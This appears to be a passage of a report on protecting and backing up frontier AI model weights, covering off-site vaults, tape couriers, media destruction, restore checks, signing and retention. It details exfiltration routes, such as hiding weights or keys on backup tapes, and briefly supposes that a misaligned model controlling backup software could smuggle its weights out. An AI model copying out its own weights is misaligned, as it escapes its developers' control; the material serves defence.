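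The most serious gap is in checkpoints that are not being served to users, because these may exist at only one site. They include checkpoints from unfinished training runs, models that the developer has decided not to release, and the checkpoint from the end of pretraining. The pretraining checkpoint is especially valuable because developers can build several later models from it. A developer with a small budget for off-site copies should therefore start with its unreleased checkpoints, even though the released model earns the revenue.

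### Storage only, or ready to resume

A storage-only site needs little equipment. A month of daily full checkpoints, stored with erasure coding, fits in a single rack of drives. Nobody has to run the model there, so the site can store encrypted copies while the keys are kept elsewhere. It also needs no researchers, no customer traffic and very little new software. A one-way link like the one for an on-site vault can bring checkpoints in. After a disaster, staff can open a return path or carry the drives away.

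The drawback, which the Daejeon fire exposed, is that the developer still needs somewhere to run the model. AI developers would find it harder than a government does to buy replacement hardware. In Haranas (2026), *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, the head of a company that works with Amazon says that AI computing capacity has become scarce.

Running a trained model takes far less hardware than training one. Each 72-chip Nvidia rack that Microsoft installs at Fairwater has about 13 TB of fast memory, more than enough to hold 2 TB of weights. A few such racks at the storage site would let the developer restart a model within hours for its own staff or its most important customers. Staff could also use them to practise restoring a model.

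Resuming a large training run at its original speed takes a second cluster of similar size. With half as many chips, a run with 40 days left would take about 80. Few developers could afford to keep that many chips idle, so the second cluster would normally do other work, such as serving customers or running experiments, and drop that work in an emergency. The developer should decide in advance which work to drop and check that the software can resume training on a different number of chips.

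The value of this readiness depends on how much harm a delay would do. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, Thiergart (2025) argued that rival states will have a steeply growing incentive to sabotage each other's models as AI takes over AI research. She thought a developer hit at that point might never catch up, and that nobody knows whether it could lose days, weeks or months and still recover. If she is right, a checkpoint in a vault without chips may survive an attack but be back in use too late for the developer to catch up.

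### The strikes on Gulf data centers

Early on 1 March 2026, Iranian drone strikes in the Gulf tested how well separate data centers protect against an enemy. The drones hit facilities of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in what may have been the first wartime attack on such sites, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. AWS said that drones directly struck two facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike damaged one in Bahrain. The damage came from blast, loss of power and the water used to fight fires.

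AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, separate data centers meant to take over from one another after a fire or power cut. The strikes disabled two of the UAE region's three zones at once, so the usual recovery plans failed, as TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains. In Bahrain, a second zone failed in April and the whole region went offline.

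On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). In Bahrain, the damage had exceeded what the region's redundancy could withstand. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones. Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or copying data they could still reach.

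The Bahrain and UAE regions are several hundred kilometres apart, in different countries, which is ample protection against a fire, a flood or a local grid failure. But a customer whose only two copies were in Bahrain and in the lost UAE zone would have lost both, because one enemy could reach both places and had the same reason to attack them. Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which claimed the strikes, said it had targeted Amazon for supporting the US military, according to Haranas. A developer choosing a second site has to consider who might attack it as well as how far away it is. On 2 March, Red Hat's *AWS Outage* (2026) advised customers to recover in other AWS regions, ideally in Europe.

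No drone hit the third UAE zone, and it kept running, but some of its services suffered because they relied on the damaged zones, as w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* reported. An AI developer could create the same dependency by keeping its login servers, its software archive or the only staff who know the restoration procedure at the main site. The surest way to find such dependencies is to cut the link between the sites and try to start the second one alone.

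Bahrain's two failures also show why transfer speed matters in a crisis. After the first, a customer with data in a surviving zone had at least four weeks to copy it out before the second. At 100 GB a day, an AI developer could have copied about 3 TB in that time, enough for the 16-bit weights of a trillion-parameter model but only a fifth of its full Adam checkpoint. With a 1.3 Gbit/s link, it could have copied the full checkpoint in a day.

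### A second perimeter

Most of the cost of a storage-only site is for protection, because a rack of drives costs little compared with the building and staff around it. Under the SL5 draft, only staff with the highest clearance may enter unescorted, and guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is outside locked containers, as running drives presumably would be. Staffing a single post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs even without cover for sick leave. A site with a training cluster costs far more, but a developer that needs a second campus for its power supply anyway pays only for the extra security and spare capacity.

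The second site also gives a thief more guards to bribe, more contractors to infiltrate and more equipment deliveries to tamper with. Keeping readable weights at two sites is less secure than keeping them at one, because breaking into either site is enough to steal them. Adding a second encryptor in series has the opposite effect, because the thief has to break both. The new site is likely to be the easier target if it is quieter, further from headquarters and staffed by people who rarely see an emergency.

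A site that only stores encrypted checkpoints limits this risk if the decryption key is kept somewhere else. A site with chips ready to run the model must be able to decrypt the checkpoints, so it needs the same protection as the first site.

The choice of suppliers involves a similar tradeoff. If both sites use the same servers and management software, one hidden flaw may let an attacker steal from both or wipe both. Using different suppliers makes it less likely that a single flaw destroys every copy, but it also gives a thief more products that might contain the one flaw needed for a theft. For a storage-only site that holds only ciphertext, different suppliers are clearly better. For a second training site, they also require the operator to maintain and test the training software on two kinds of hardware.

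## Copies carried on tape or drives to a vault

A developer without a second site can move a checkpoint off site by hand. Staff write it to a tape or drive inside the weight enclave, carry it out past the guards and lock it in a vault that a disaster at the main site can't reach. The copy doesn't cross the network, so the developer doesn't have to loosen the egress limit.

Official rules disagree about whether backups may be carried off site on physical media. NIST's commentary on its backup controls, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *System Backup*, lets an organisation send backups to another site either electronically or by shipping the media. The SL5 draft requires encrypted media for anything above the enclave's cap. But a tape would count toward RAND's level 5 cap of 50 GB a month, because the cap exempts only weights moved through RAND's special security module.

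### Tape compared with solid-state drives

Most backup tapes use a format called LTO (Linear Tape-Open). The newest generation, LTO-10, comes in cartridges of 30 and 40 TB, and a drive writes up to 400 MB per second, according to the LTO Program's *LTO-10® Technology*. The advertised capacities of 75 and 100 TB are for data that compresses 2.5 to 1. Model weights compress far less than that, and encrypted data doesn't compress at all.

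The smaller cartridge holds two 14 TB checkpoints, and one drive running at full speed writes each in about 9.7 hours. Reading a checkpoint back to check it takes another 9.7 hours. If sealing the cartridge and driving it to the vault takes four or five more hours, the checkpoint is about a day old when it arrives. With one delivery a day, the newest copy in the vault is between one and two days old. Splitting each checkpoint over four drives cuts the writing time to 2.4 hours, but couriers must then guard four cartridges, and the developer needs all four to restore the model.

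The table compares LTO-10 with the large solid-state drives (SSDs) that data centers use, which store data as electric charge in flash memory.

| | LTO-10 tape | Data center SSD |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 30 or 40 TB | Over 100 TB for the largest |
| Time to write 14 TB | 9.7 hours | About 1.3 hours at 3 GB per second |
| Shelf life without power | Decades | Months to years, depending on wear and heat |
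| Write-once version | Yes | Rare |

Tape is better than SSDs for a vault because the charge that stores data in an SSD slowly leaks away. The usual industry standard requires a data center SSD at the end of its rated life to hold its data for only three months without power at 40 °C. A lightly used drive in a cool room lasts much longer, but a developer who wants to keep a checkpoint for years would have to power up the drives and refresh them. SSDs are more useful for a daily courier to a second site, because they are fast and staff copy the data off within hours, so shelf life doesn't matter.

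The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security agency, recommends immutable storage for all backups in its *September 2026 changes* (2026). An LTO drive will not overwrite a write-once cartridge, and this protection doesn't rely on a clock or an administrator's account, though a fire or a strong magnet can still destroy the cartridge. IBM lists a write-once version of its 30 TB cartridge but not of its 40 TB one.

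Tape's main drawback is that LTO-10 drives can't read older tapes, and the LTO Program hasn't decided whether the next generation will read LTO-10. If a fire at the main site destroys a developer's only LTO-10 drives, the developer can't read its tapes until replacements arrive. The developer should therefore keep working drives at the vault or wherever it plans to restore the model.

### From the enclave to the vault

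Governments publish the most detailed rules for carrying secrets on tapes and drives. The main American rules are in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). Australia's are in its Information Security Manual, which includes the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for media* (2026). Neither government wrote its rules for AI developers, but most of the rules would suit a checkpoint with little change.

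The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping a register of all removable media, such as tape cartridges, checking it regularly, and labelling each item with the sensitivity of its contents. It also recommends sanitising new media before first use in case they contain malicious code. Staff can't sanitise a write-once cartridge by overwriting it, so they would have to check that it is blank instead.

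Someone must then authorise the export. For secret and top-secret systems, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026) call for a reviewer to approve and digitally sign the data before export. The reviewer can be a person or a system, but must be approved for the role by the chief information security officer. During export, staff check the signature and search any text for keywords. The keyword search is useless for a checkpoint, which is almost entirely numbers. It is better to have a second team encrypt the same checkpoint independently and compare the results, as with encrypted uploads.

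Next, staff write the data to tape. An LTO-10 drive can encrypt data with AES-256 as it writes, but only if the software supplies a key, so one wrong setting can produce an unencrypted tape. A separate encrypting device between the backup software and the drive is safer. For SSDs, the Australian Signals Directorate prefers encrypting the whole disk to encrypting individual files, because the operating system may leave unencrypted copies in temporary locations. In either case, the key travels separately from the tape or drive, split among custodians.

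Staff then read the whole tape back and compare checksums. They should use a different drive, because a misaligned drive can write tapes that only it can read. They should also try to read the tape without the key and confirm that they can't.

After this check, they seal the cartridge in a numbered tamper-evident bag, lock it in a case and record the transfer. The Australian rules suggest recording who authorised the transfer, what moved, and where, when, why and how it moved. For secret systems, staff should check these logs in full at least once a month. A monthly check is too slow for a developer that sends out a complete model every day, because a thief could have a missing tape for weeks before anyone noticed.

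NIST requires organisations to protect media in transit, allow only authorised people to handle it and document each step. It lists encryption and locked containers as suitable protections. Organisations can also name a custodian, who can hand the cartridge to someone else as long as it is always clear who is responsible for it. Extending the SL5 draft's rule about working in pairs to cover the vehicle also makes sense.

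A standard set of controls may not include these precautions. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US government use, sorts NIST's controls into baselines of increasing strictness. FedRAMP's *Media Protection (MP)* shows that no baseline includes the named-custodian rule, and its *Contingency Planning (CP)* shows the same for the rule that two people must approve the destruction of a backup.

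Tape's slow read speed limits how much a dishonest courier can copy in transit. Copying a full 14 TB checkpoint from tape takes 9.7 hours, so a two-hour trip leaves time to copy only about 2.9 TB. Copying the same checkpoint from a fast SSD, at 7 GB per second, takes only 33 minutes. Even on tape, though, 2.9 TB is more than the 16-bit weights take up, so a courier could copy them and still arrive on time.

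### Storage, return and destruction

The vault needs strong protection of its own. FedRAMP reproduces NIST's requirement that an alternate storage site have controls equivalent to those of the main site. Applied to a frontier model, that requirement would exclude most commercial tape warehouses. The developer also has to plan how to reach the vault in a disaster that affects the whole area, such as a flood that blocks the roads.

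At the vault, staff check the seal and enter the cartridge in the inventory. NIST expects them to record every item that anyone takes out or returns. An optional control calls for logging each attempt to enter the storage area. Staff should also count the cartridges regularly and inspect the seals.

A seal shows only that nobody has opened the bag, so some tapes also need a reading test. *CP-9 System Backup*, a copy of NIST's commentary, suggests decrypting a random sample of backups from the storage site and comparing them with the originals. One drive would need about 12 days to read 30 daily checkpoints, so testing a sample is more practical than testing them all. The vault could keep a drive for reading tests without keeping the key, since checking encrypted data against its checksum doesn't require decryption. Fujifilm (2026), which makes the 40 TB cartridge, recommends using it at 15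 to 35 °C and 20 to 80% humidity.

To restore a model, couriers bring the cartridge to a site with an LTO-10 drive and suitable chips, and the custodians bring their shares of the key. Reading the tape takes 9.7 hours on one drive, so recovery takes at least half a day including travel, even if the chips are ready. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends scanning incoming data for malicious content and quarantining anything that fails. It also prefers write-once media for transfers between security domains, because a compromised system at the destination can't write data to the cartridge for someone to carry elsewhere.

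When the developer no longer needs the copy, it can reuse or destroy an ordinary cartridge. The Australian Signals Directorate asks for one complete overwrite with random data, then a read-back, before a modern tape is reused. Together these take nearly 42 hours on a 30 TB cartridge. SSDs need at least two overwrites, because they spread data around to reduce wear and the first overwrite may miss some blocks. Tapes and SSDs that held secret or top-secret data keep their classification even after sanitisation. A developer applying the same caution to weights would reuse media only inside the enclave and destroy it at the end of its life.

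The Australian rules allow staff to burn, cut or mill tapes, or erase them with a sufficiently strong magnet called a degausser. Cutting and milling must leave pieces no larger than 9 mm. On a 40 TB LTO-10 tape, a 9 mm square holds about 190 MB. Waste from top-secret media can be handled as ordinary official waste only if the pieces are 3 mm or smaller, and a 3 mm square holds about 21 MB. Reading such a small piece would take a laboratory, but a fixed size limit gives less protection as tapes become denser, because each piece holds more data.

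At least two cleared people should watch the destruction of the most closely controlled material and sign a certificate. The Australian Signals Directorate doesn't allow outside contractors to destroy this material.

Staff can also destroy the key. NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, revised in September 2025, defines sanitisation as making access to data infeasible "for a given level of effort". Destroying the key is enough against an ordinary thief but perhaps not against a state, so a developer should destroy both the key and the tape.

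### A whole model in one hand

A limit on outbound transfers protects a large model because its size makes it slow to send over the network, but someone can carry a tape of it out by hand. According to Fujifilm, an LTO-10 cartridge is about 10 cm square and 2 cm thick. A 30 TB cartridge can hold fifteen copies of a trillion-parameter model in 16-bit form. Sending that much data over the network would take 300 days at 100 GB a day.

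Banks have lost many backup tapes in transit. On 27 February 2008, the storage firm Archive Systems was moving ten boxes by truck for Bank of New York Mellon, and one never arrived. Finextra's *Bank of New York Mellon breach hits 4.5m customers* reported that the missing box held six to ten unencrypted tapes with the details of about 4.5 million customers. According to *BONY data tapes lost in Transit*, the bank admitted that the truck had a broken lock and had been left unattended several times.

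Three years earlier, the delivery company UPS had lost tapes from the lender CitiFinancial with data on 3.9 million customers. In *CitiFinancial Drops Backup Tapes After Data Loss*, Shread (2005) reports that the lender responded by planning to encrypt its data and send it electronically. An AI developer can encrypt its tapes too, but an egress limit rules out sending the data electronically.

Tapes also disappear from storage. Michigan Public (2005) reported that an outside storage company had misplaced Time Warner tapes with data on 600,000 current and former employees. Caslon's *Data Losses* lists tapes missing from Marriott's timeshare business, with data on more than 206,000 people. In 2012, TD Bank told customers it could neither find a set of backup tapes nor explain their disappearance, according to *Missing backup tapes reported to TD Bank customers* (2012).

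Tapes probably go missing more often than these cases suggest. Many US laws don't require a company to notify customers if the lost data was encrypted, so the public record is likely to leave out encrypted tapes. The cases are also of little use for judging the risk of deliberate theft. Citigroup, CitiFinancial's parent, had no evidence that anyone had used its data, and TD Bank knew of no misuse either, but a frontier model would attract thieves who knew what they were looking for.

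Even if losses are rare, frequent deliveries make one likely eventually. If a developer sends out one cartridge a day and loses one in 10,000, the chance of losing at least one in ten years is about 31%. The developer can't rely on a thief lacking the equipment to read a lost cartridge, because anyone with enough money can buy an LTO drive. People's Bank made that argument to customers after losing a tape, eWeek reported, saying that nobody could read it without a "sophisticated mainframe and equipment".

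It is safer to store each cartridge's wrapped key away from the tape. If a cartridge is late and the couriers can't account for it, staff can destroy every copy of its key without affecting other backups. The developer loses one day's backup, but a thief can't read the tape unless the encryption fails.

### Writable ports and a counted stock

The tape drive creates a risk even before any cartridge leaves the building, because it bypasses the network cap. If the cap is 100 GB a day, the drive can write a full day's allowance in about four minutes and copy 2 TB of weights in 83 minutes. Any other port that accepts a storage device can also bypass the cap.

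An intruder could smuggle out model weights in the unused space on an approved backup tape. A 14 TB checkpoint leaves 16 TB free on a 30 TB cartridge, enough for eight copies of the 16-bit weights. Compromised backup software could write the weights there, encrypted with the intruder's own key. An accomplice at the vault could then read them, unless the separate encrypting device had added its own layer of encryption. That device should also stop writing at the approved size. A misaligned model that controlled the backup software could do the same, but it would still need somebody to carry the tape and read it.

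The cartridge also contains a small memory chip, which the drive reads and writes by radio. The LTO Program gives the chip's capacity as 32,736 bytes, enough for about a thousand 256-bit keys. An intruder who controlled the drive and had the tape's key could hide the key on the chip, so staff should check the chip before releasing the cartridge.

The surest protection is to have as few writable ports as possible. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security describes putting physical cages over ports, removing the ability to write to portable devices and allowing only approved devices. A developer could have a single writing station in a locked room, with two people present whenever it runs, and remove or block the external ports on every other machine. Allowing only tape at that station also helps because a cartridge is hard to hide. A thief with access to an open port could copy the 16-bit weights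 onto a 2 TB memory card the size of a fingernail.

SSDs are harder to control because they are standard parts of most servers. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security lists them among the media that resist sanitisation, and an optional control would ban all such media, but a training cluster can hardly do without them. Someone could carry weights out on any of the cluster's drives, and a failed drive gives staff an ordinary reason to remove it. NIST requires approval and sanitisation of storage before equipment leaves for repair, but a broken drive may be impossible to overwrite. The Australian Signals Directorate says that staff should destroy such media before disposal.

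Keeping a fixed, counted stock of tapes and drives helps to show how much data could have left. If the developer registers every item and can account for all but m of them, each with capacity C, the missing items hold at most m × C, provided nobody has brought in other media. With an egress limit R, at most R × t can leave over the network in time t. The network bound grows slowly, which gives staff time to notice a theft, but the media bound jumps from zero to 30 TB when one LTO-10 cartridge goes missing, which is more than a whole model.

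Counting cartridges reveals a theft but doesn't slow it down. It can also miss a cartridge that is taken out, copied and returned between counts. Guards need to search people on the way out to stop even the first stolen cartridge, and on the way in to keep out unregistered media. These searches are easier if the developer shreds all broken drives inside the enclave and keeps its spare cartridges there. The only storage device allowed out is then the day's sealed cartridge, and the guards can check its seal number against the signed export order.

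## Restoring a checkpoint and knowing that it is sound

Bringing a checkpoint back carries less risk of theft than sending it out, because egress limits apply only to outbound data. The site that decrypts the weights still needs the same protection as the original site.

Integrity is harder to protect when a checkpoint comes back in. The copy may have spent months with storage companies, couriers and vault staff whom the developer doesn't fully control. Once restored, it becomes the model that customers use and that later models build on. An attacker who can't break into the enclave could instead tamper with the backup and wait for, or cause, a disaster that forces the developer to restore it. Some file formats add to the danger. PyTorch, the most widely used training software, has long saved checkpoints in Python's pickle format, which can contain code that runs when software opens the file.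 A format that can hold only numbers is safer, and staff should check every file before anything opens it.

### From an empty building to a running model

Someone needs to be in charge of a recovery. Google's advice on security incidents is for the incident commander to appoint a remediation lead while the investigation is still under way. The lead writes a recovery checklist and assembles a team, mainly from the people who build and run the systems every day. After an attack, this team has to treat every machine and account from the old site as compromised until someone has checked it.

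The team then needs a guarded building with suitable chips, such as a second site with standby accelerators, and should install all software from copies it can verify. Old spare parts can cause trouble. In *Design for Recovery*, a chapter of Google's book on secure and reliable systems, Joyner, McCune and colleagues note that a part left in a storeroom for years still has its old firmware (the software built into a device). If the supplier has changed its signing keys since then, the part will reject the latest update. They suggest installing the intermediate updates in order, or signing each update with both the old and the new key. Spare encryptors and hardware security modules at a recovery site could easily have this problem.

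Staff also need working accounts, and enough key custodians have to reach the site with their shares. A thief could phone the custodians about an invented fire and send them to the wrong building. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that tricking people by phone was the second most common way into the networks that Google's security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, at 11% of intrusions. Custodians should confirm the emergency with someone they know, on a number they already have.

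While the custodians travel, the team can fetch the ciphertext and check it against the recorded checksums, since neither step requires a key. Once the custodians have loaded their shares, the module unwraps the data key, and each machine decrypts and checks its own part of the checkpoint. The software then loads the values onto the chips, dividing the checkpoint differently if the new cluster has a different number of chips.

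*Deploying AI Systems Securely*, guidance from the NSA and its partners, recommends validating an AI system before deployment. This is as necessary for a restored model as for a new one. For a finished model, staff can repeat prompts whose answers they recorded before the disaster and compare the results. The comparison has to allow for small differences, because another type of chip may round differently. For an unfinished model, the team can run a more precise test using the training log. They repeat a few hundred training steps from the checkpoint on the same data and check that the loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors, follows the logged curve.

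Once the model passes its tests, staff can resume training or customer traffic, preferably gradually. They also replace every password and key that the lost site held and restart the backup jobs.

All this might take a day or two, much of it travel and testing, but it can take months if chips aren't ready. After the Daejeon fire, the South Korean government took 95 days to restore every affected system, according to Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*.

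### Dependencies that lead back to the lost site

A recovery can stall when it depends on something inside the system that failed. For example, the restore instructions may be on a server at the burnt site, or the login system may need a certificate that only the login system can issue. Engineers call this a circular dependency, and it is easy to miss because it causes no problems until a disaster.

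An expensive outage at Facebook on 4 October 2021 began when an engineer's command during routine maintenance disconnected all of the company's data centers from one another. A bug in the tool that should have blocked the command let it through. The servers that direct the rest of the internet to Facebook then withdrew their own addresses, as they were designed to do whenever they lost contact with the data centers.

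The next day, Facebook (2021) explained why the repair was slow. Engineers normally fixed such faults over the network, but both the main network and the emergency one were down. Many of their diagnostic tools also depended on the unreachable address servers. The company had to send people to the data centers, where strict physical security delayed them, and the routers were hard to modify even with physical access. Facebook still considered the everyday security worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That is probably the right choice for AI developers too, but they should know how long their own staff would need to get into the data centers.

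An outage can also cut staff off from each other. When the Canadian operator Rogers lost its core network in July 2022, its staff relied on Rogers phones and internet connections, so the company had to send them competitors' SIM cards. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024) found that engineers could not see the error logs at first and took about 14 hours to identify the cause.

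A smaller incident at Google is closer to what key custodians might face. To restart a password manager, engineers needed a smart card from a safe, but the safe's combination was stored in the password manager. Engineers in Australia drilled their safe open, but the card still produced an error. They took another hour to work out that they were inserting it the wrong way.

To find such loops, a developer can go through the recovery checklist and write down where each item is and what staff need to reach it. If anything they need is only at the main site, it needs another copy elsewhere. Most of these items are small, such as instructions, phone numbers, the software that runs the model, and the list of what exists and where. That list can be hard to rebuild. Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709* reported that officials raised the number of affected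 systems from 647 to 709 almost two weeks after the Daejeon fire. A kit with all of these items can be sent off site within a normal egress limit, but it needs protection because an attacker could use it to find the copies and custodians.

Login systems deserve particular attention in recovery tests. Only one company tests recovery of its identity systems each year for every four that test recovery of their office data, according to figures from the backup company Keepit in Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026).

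### Hashes, hash trees and signatures

The basic tool for checking a restored file is a cryptographic hash, a short number calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte hash.

A large checkpoint is split over thousands of files, so the developer needs a hash for each one and a way to protect the list of hashes, such as a digital signature. The developer signs the list with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that nobody has changed it since. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has designed a format for models that puts one such signature over the hashes of all the files. Staff from Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer announced version 1.0 of the software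 in April 2025. According to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025), it can sign with an ordinary key pair or through Sigstore, a signing service. An isolated network would need the key pair, since Sigstore normally works online.

According to the documentation of *model-signing 1.1.1*, the software first checks the signature on the list and then recalculates the hash of every file. At 1 GB per second, one processor core would take almost four hours to hash 14 TB, but 2,000 machines hashing 7 GB each in parallel would take seven seconds.

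A hash tree lets each machine check its data in small chunks without holding the full list of hashes. Suppose a file has four chunks, A, B, C and D. The software hashes each chunk, then hashes the pair of results for A and B and the pair for C and D, and finally hashes those two results together. The developer signs only this last hash, called the root. To check chunk C, a machine recalculates the root from C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B, then compares it with the signed root. A 14 TB checkpoint in chunks of 1 MB has 14 million chunk hashes, which take up 448 MB, but checking any one chunk takes only 24 hashes, or 768 bytes. A machine can therefore reject a damaged chunk as it arrives and request it again.

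These checks detect damaged, missing and swapped files. They also detect false checkpoints, which encryption alone may not prevent. If the backup system wraps its data keys with a public key, anyone who has that key can encrypt a false checkpoint that the custodians' private key will open without error, but that checkpoint won't have the developer's signature.

A signature shows only that the files haven't changed since someone signed them. If an intruder altered the weights before they were signed, or used a stolen key to sign altered weights, the check will still pass. Sharif notes in a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force that signing model files also doesn't cover where the training data came from.

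### Telling the latest version from an old one

If a storage company returns an older checkpoint instead of the newest one, that checkpoint will pass all these checks, even if it dates from before the developer fixed a dangerous behaviour.

Software companies have a similar problem when attackers reinstall an old release with a known flaw. Joyner and colleagues describe a defence in which each release has a security version number, and the device rejects any release whose number is below a minimum that the device keeps outside the release. They raise the minimum only after the new release has proved stable, so that engineers can still undo a bad update.

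A developer can't copy this scheme exactly, because restoring a much older checkpoint is sometimes the purpose of the backup. It is more useful to keep a signed record of every checkpoint, containing its number, date and root hash, and the hash of the previous record. The previous record's hash links the records into a chain, so anyone who changes an old record has to change every later one. Staff can then choose an old version deliberately, but nobody can pass it off as the newest. The vault should also sign a receipt for each copy, because the cluster's newest checkpoint may never have arrived.

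These records have to be kept where the backup's keepers can't alter them, such as with several custodians in different cities. The egress limit is no obstacle, because at 300 bytes per record, even 155 checkpoints a day add up to only about 47 KB. But a 32-byte hash looks just like a 256-bit key, so an intruder could send out a key in place of the hash. To catch this, a second machine should recalculate each root before the record leaves.

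The certificates that tie a public key to its owner usually expire, so a year-old checkpoint may fail its signature check even though nothing is wrong with it. Staff under pressure may then turn off signature checking, which Joyner and colleagues consider worse than having no expiry date. They recommend checking whether the certificate was valid when the signature was made, or replacing expiry dates with a list of keys that the company no longer trusts.

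An intruder who briefly controls the signing system can also sign one release with the highest possible version number, making devices reject every genuine release that follows. To recover, the developer needs a trusted way to revoke the stolen key and reset the version number.

### Intruders who went unnoticed

To recover from tampering that happened before signing, the developer needs a checkpoint from before the intruder arrived, so it must keep copies for longer than an intruder can stay hidden.

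In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the median intruder went unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Kutscher gives a median of 122 days for espionage and nearly 400 days for intrusions that used Brickstorm, malware that hides on network devices where security software usually can't run. These figures leave out intruders nobody has found, so the real times are probably longer. A developer should plan for the longer figures, because a saboteur gains by staying hidden, while an extortion gang has to reveal itself to get paid.

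If an intruder stays unnoticed for D days and the copies of that age are G days apart, the newest clean copy may be up to D + G days old when staff discover the intrusion, so they have to keep copies for at least that long. The schedule below does this for all three of Mandiant's figures without keeping every daily copy.

| Copies | Kept for | Number on hand | Covers an intruder unnoticed for up to |
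|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 28 days | 28 | 27 days |
| Every 7th day | 140 days | 16 more | 133 days |
| Every 28th day | 448 days | 11 more | 420 days |

The 55 copies take up 770 TB at 14 TB each, before any redundancy. Keeping every daily copy for 448 days would take about 6,300 TB. The software can set each immutable copy's expiry date when it writes the copy. When staff discover an intrusion, they should extend all the dates at once, so that no clean copy expires during the investigation. This schedule needs an on-site vault, a courier or a fast link to a second site, because at 100 GB a day only three full checkpoints could leave the site in 448 days.

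Staff also have to work out which copies are clean, which requires logs from the time of the break-in. Kutscher warns that staff can't learn how a 400-day intrusion began from the usual 90 days of logs. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* specifically recommends protecting logs in immutable backup storage. A developer should keep its logs for at least as long as it keeps its oldest checkpoint.

Long retention is less useful for a model still in training. If the run has lasted 100 days and the intruder has been inside for 122, no checkpoint from that run is older than the intrusion. The developer could start again or test whether the intruder altered the weights. To run the test, staff restart from one checkpoint on clean machines, repeat the training up to the next checkpoint and compare the result with the saved copy. If the software forces a fixed order of arithmetic, the two should match exactly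 on the same type of hardware. Otherwise, they should be close, and a small alteration could escape notice. Repeating the interval between two daily copies takes the whole cluster a day, so staff could check only a sample. The test also can't detect poisoned training data, because the repeat would use the same data.

### How often restores fail, and how to practise them

Surveys suggest that many organisations overrate their backups. In Arcserve's *Benchmark Data Resilience in 2026*, 65.1% of respondents were confident of recovering from ransomware within 48 hours, but only 35.4% had met their recovery point and recovery time targets in tests. Dell's *Resilience Debt* gives a recovery success rate of 55% for organisations that test at least monthly and 35% for those that test infrequently. In a February 2024 survey by the research firm IDC (2025), respondents cited backup problems, such as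 corrupted copies and damaged tapes, in about a third of the cases where they had lost data.

Dell and Arcserve sell backup products, and none of these surveys is about AI checkpoints. Well-run organisations may also both test more and recover better, so testing probably doesn't account for the whole 20-point difference. Still, if even frequent testers fail almost half the time, a developer shouldn't count on a backup that nobody has restored.

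A realistic drill could itself expose the weights, so AI developers can practise with a dummy that isn't secret. A public model such as Kimi K3 is suitable because it is large and its correct behaviour is known. Staff can add random data, which doesn't compress, until the dummy is as large as a real checkpoint. They then encrypt it with a practice key, split that key among the custodians and store the ciphertext wherever the real backups go. On the day of the drill, the custodians travel, the team fetches and checks the files, and the model has to answer test questions correctly.

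The dummy should start outside the secured site so that it doesn't use up the egress allowance. Drills of the outbound half are practical with tape, but a thief could use them to put real weights on the cartridge in place of the dummy. A second team can guard against this with the usual check, encrypting the same data and comparing the results. The team needs no access to the real weights because the dummy is public.

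Restoring a dummy doesn't test whether the real tapes are readable or the real key cards work. To test these, the developer can restore an actual checkpoint inside a secure site, either from the on-site vault to a separate group of machines in the same enclave or at a second site with a few racks of chips. The weights never leave protected space, and staff erase the extra copy afterwards. Custodians can also test their cards by repeating the trial decryption from the key ceremony.

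Joyner and colleagues advise making the emergency system the same as the everyday one, only faster, because "untested emergency practices won't work when you need them". A developer could do this by loading the vault's copy of the checkpoint, instead of the cluster's, for a routine job such as a weekly evaluation of the model. Engineers would then discover a broken restore within a week.

Larger drills test things that a single restore doesn't. Facebook regularly runs "storm" exercises, in which it takes a whole data center or region offline. These helped it recover from its 2021 outage. Power use at individual data centers had dropped by tens of megawatts, and restoring everything at once could have damaged electrical systems, but engineers knew from the drills how to bring the load back gradually. However, Facebook had never practised losing the network that connected all its sites. An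 AI developer can run the equivalent drill by cutting the link to the main site and starting the second site without it, using the dummy.

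## How the number of copies trades loss against theft

Each extra copy of a checkpoint makes the developer less likely to lose the model and a thief more likely to get it. A simple probability model shows how fast the two risks change. Suppose a developer keeps n full, readable copies at separate sites. In a given year, a disaster destroys each copy with probability p, and a thief steals it with probability q. What happens at one site doesn't affect the others.

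The developer loses the model only if disasters destroy every copy, which has probability p^n. The thief needs only one copy and fails at every site with probability (1 − q)^n, so the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − q)^n.

If each copy independently has a 1% chance of being lost and a 1% chance of being stolen, a second copy cuts the chance of losing the model from 1% to 0.01% and raises the chance of theft from 1% to 1.99%. A third copy cuts the chance of loss to 0.0001% and raises the chance of theft to 2.97%. Because the second copy removes almost all the risk of loss, later copies reduce it only slightly, but each adds nearly one percentage point to the risk of theft.

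These percentages are only illustrative, because developers don't publish such figures and the true ones depend on the site and the attacker. Thiergart and colleagues plan for operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. If such an attacker had a 30% chance of success against each site, it would have a 51% chance of succeeding against at least one of two.

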